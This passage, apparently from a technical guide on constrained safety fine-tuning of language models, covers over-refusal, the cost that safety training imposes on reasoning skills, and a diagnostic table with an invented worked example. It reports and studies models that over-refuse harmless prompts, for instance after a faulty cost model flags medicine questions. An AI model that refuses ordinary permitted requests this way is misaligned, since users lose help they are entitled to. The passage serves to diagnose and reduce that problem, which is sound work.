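SEAR's final 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with compliance on harmless prompts from XSTest and two other tests. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers scored 0.892. The combined measure is a poor substitute for the two separate rates because it is their quadratic mean. A score of 0.93 could mean 93 percent on both, or 100 percent on one and about 85 percent on the other. SEAR uses a KL penalty but no cost limit or multiplier, so it shows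 that reward design can reduce over-refusal but doesn't show that constraints cause it.

### What alignment has cost in unrelated skills

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked the small model OpenLLaMA-3B through preference training. In the main experiments, the model generated several responses to each prompt and then trained on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension steadily got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so a single test partway through would not have shown the loss.

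Lin and colleagues found that averaging the model's parameters from before and after training balanced reward and retained skills better than nearly all the other methods they compared. Replaying pretraining text did worse on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much text as preference data, though that text was only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Averaging with different weights for different layers raised Zephyr-7B's reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and its responses also won more comparisons. A developer can try averaging without another training run. None of the three training algorithms tested in the study had a cost constraint.

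Reasoning models can lose much more. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response consisted of a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contained long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed by the percentage of harmful answers to harmful questions.

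| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 65.20 | 40.40 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 91.60 | 58.59 | 60.40 |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 48.80 | 35.35 | 0.80 |
| with SafeChain | 30.00 | 87.40 | 51.52 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at all three reasoning tests than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain damaged reasoning less but left more harmful answers. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. On a DeepSeek model, it lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data damages reasoning less when it resembles what the model already writes.

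All of this was supervised fine-tuning, without a cost model or a multiplier. It took ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors, which shows how quickly the wrong data can ruin a skill. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model just before safety training. By that definition, DirectRefusal's safety tax averaged 30.9 points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys several remedies, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

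Evidence from constrained language-model training is scarcer. The models that Niu and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF lost a lot of mathematical skill, but they also had safety problems. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applied constraints to supervised fine-tuning, with a separate limit for each training example. The model refused 99.8 percent of the time in the safety test and won 45.0 percent of instruction-following comparisons against its base model, a modest but measurable loss, since 50 percent would be a tie. A fixed penalty, set equally for safe and unsafe prompts, penalized refusals too heavily on safe prompts and too lightly on unsafe ones. The paper's constrained objective differs from a limit on a learned cost, so the size of the loss may not carry over to training with such a limit.

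### From symptom to cause

Different faults can produce the same symptom, so a developer should run a test before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ climbs without rest | The limit is out of reach, or the cost model scores harmless responses too high | Have people relabel flagged responses, then check whether useful samples from the reference model can meet the limit | Correct the cost model or loosen the limit |
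| $\lambda$ and cost oscillate | The multiplier reacts too late or too strongly | Rerun with $\lambda$ frozen near the middle of its swings | Use smaller steps or add a proportional term |
| Refusals cluster around certain words | The cost model gives false alarms, or the policy has overgeneralized from refusals | Relabel flagged answers, then replace the cost model | Add harmless examples with those words to the data for whichever model is at fault |
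| Cost and reward are both low from the first updates | The critics rank actions wrongly, or $\lambda$ starts too high | Compare the critics' predictions with real returns, and restart with a lower $\lambda$ | Refit the critics or lower the starting $\lambda$ |
| Safety results are good but unrelated skills decline | Updates have spread to inputs that training never samples | Run the same fine-tuning without the constraint | Protect those skills with ordinary data or restricted updates |
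| Answers become nearly identical | The policy has collapsed onto a few high-scoring responses | Rerun with a larger KL weight | Keep the larger weight or stop rewarding scores above a threshold |

Freezing $\lambda$ separates the effect of a high penalty from the effect of a changing one. If a run with $\lambda$ frozen at its final value does the same damage, the remaining question is why the limit required such a high value. If the damage disappears, the updates to $\lambda$ caused it. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on eight simulated robot tasks. They trained policies at 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, picked the best for each cost limit, and compared it with automatic updates over ten random seeds.

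In PointGoal, where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the reward from 22.8 to 6.6 under standard updates to $\lambda$. With the best frozen $\lambda$, it fell from 23.8 to 5.8, so the strict limit itself was the problem. In PointCircle at a limit of 25, however, the updates made some runs much worse. The reward was 41.8 with a standard deviation of 10.3 across seeds under standard updates, compared with 45.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1 with the frozen $\lambda$. These robots learned from scratch, but the same test of freezing $\lambda$ works equally well for a pretrained policy.

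The distinction matters for older results too. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the robot cost limit from the usual 25 to 0 and found that Lagrangian methods no longer earned a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, but the PointGoal result suggests that the limit of 0 may also have contributed.

A sweep of frozen values also gives a sensible ceiling for $\lambda$. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the largest tested value up to which the reward stayed above 75 percent of its level without a penalty. That value was 1 in one task and 30 in two others, so a ceiling from one task can't be assumed to suit another. If the sweep suggests that the updates to $\lambda$ are the cause, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026)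 offers a newer alternative to PID control that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though the paper tested it only in simulation. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, warns that a high starting $\lambda$ or a high learning rate for $\lambda$ can by itself cause low reward.

People should relabel flagged answers without seeing the cost model's scores. Another language model is a weaker check because it may share the cost model's fault. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that a judge can wrongly flag harmless XSTest prompts because they contain sensitive words. The sample should also include some unflagged answers, or the developer will find the cost model's false alarms but not the harmful answers it missed.

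The first step in replacing the cost model can be to rescore saved responses with another one, which takes little compute. If the two models disagree mainly on harmless answers, a short training run with the replacement shows whether the disagreement affects the policy. The replacement needs the same human check because it may make different errors.

The developer can check a critic by starting several simulations from the same state, taking a different first action in each and letting the current policy finish. After a few repeats, the developer ranks the actions by their average real return and compares that ranking with the critic's. Methods without critics, such as GRPO, don't need this test.

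The run without the constraint should drop only the cost term and keep the same prompts, reward model, KL weight and number of updates. If the mathematics score falls by 10 points with the constraint and by 6 without it, the constraint accounts for about 4 of the points lost. When training divides its updates by $1 + \lambda$, as Safe RLHF does, dropping the cost term also increases the weight on the reward, so the two runs should also be compared at equal KL divergence.

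### An invented diagnosis

In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a chatbot with a cost limit of −2. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 1 and changes by 0.05 times the excess over the limit after each update. Over the first 100 updates the excess averages 0.8, which raises $\lambda$ to 5. The average cost then sticks at −1.8. That leaves an excess of 0.2, and after another 300 updates $\lambda$ has reached 8 and is still rising. On a separate set of 500 harmless questions, refusals have increased from 20 to 155, or from 4 to 31 percent. Programming scores haven't changed.

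The developer first reruns the training without the cost term, then with $\lambda$ frozen at two values:

| Model | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4% |
| Constrained run, $\lambda$ rising to 8 | 31% |
| No cost term | 5% |
| $\lambda$ frozen at 2 | 7% |
| $\lambda$ frozen at 8 | 30% |

Refusals barely rise without the cost term, so ordinary fine-tuning isn't the cause. A steady multiplier of 8 does almost the same damage as an unstable one, so the instability isn't the cause either. The remaining question is why the run needs such a high penalty.

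The developer samples 1,000 of the policy's responses to training prompts. The cost model flags 120 of them, but people judge only 20 of those to be harmful. The other 100 are all responses to prompts that name a medicine, and 30 of them are refusals. A refusal with a positive cost is a strong clue that the cost model is wrong, since a refusal is hard to make safer. When the developer replaces each medicine's name with the name of a food and scores the same responses again, their costs fall by 4 points on average, for both answers and refusals.

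Prompts about medicines make up 10 percent of the data, so the error adds 0.4 to the average cost. The true average is therefore −2.2, and the policy has met its limit. But refusing a question about medicine doesn't remove the error, so the apparent violation never ends. The rising $\lambda$ applies to every prompt, so the refusals are spread across all subjects even though the error affects only one.

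Because the error is the same for every response to a given prompt, moving the limit to −1.6 would remove the false violation. The developer corrects the cost model instead, so the repair still works if the share of medical prompts changes. The new run starts from the reference model because the damaged policy may rarely produce the useful answers it would need to relearn. This time $\lambda$ settles at 2.3, and the model refuses 8 percent of the harmless questions. People find 24 harmful responses in a new sample of 1,000, compared with 20 before the repair.
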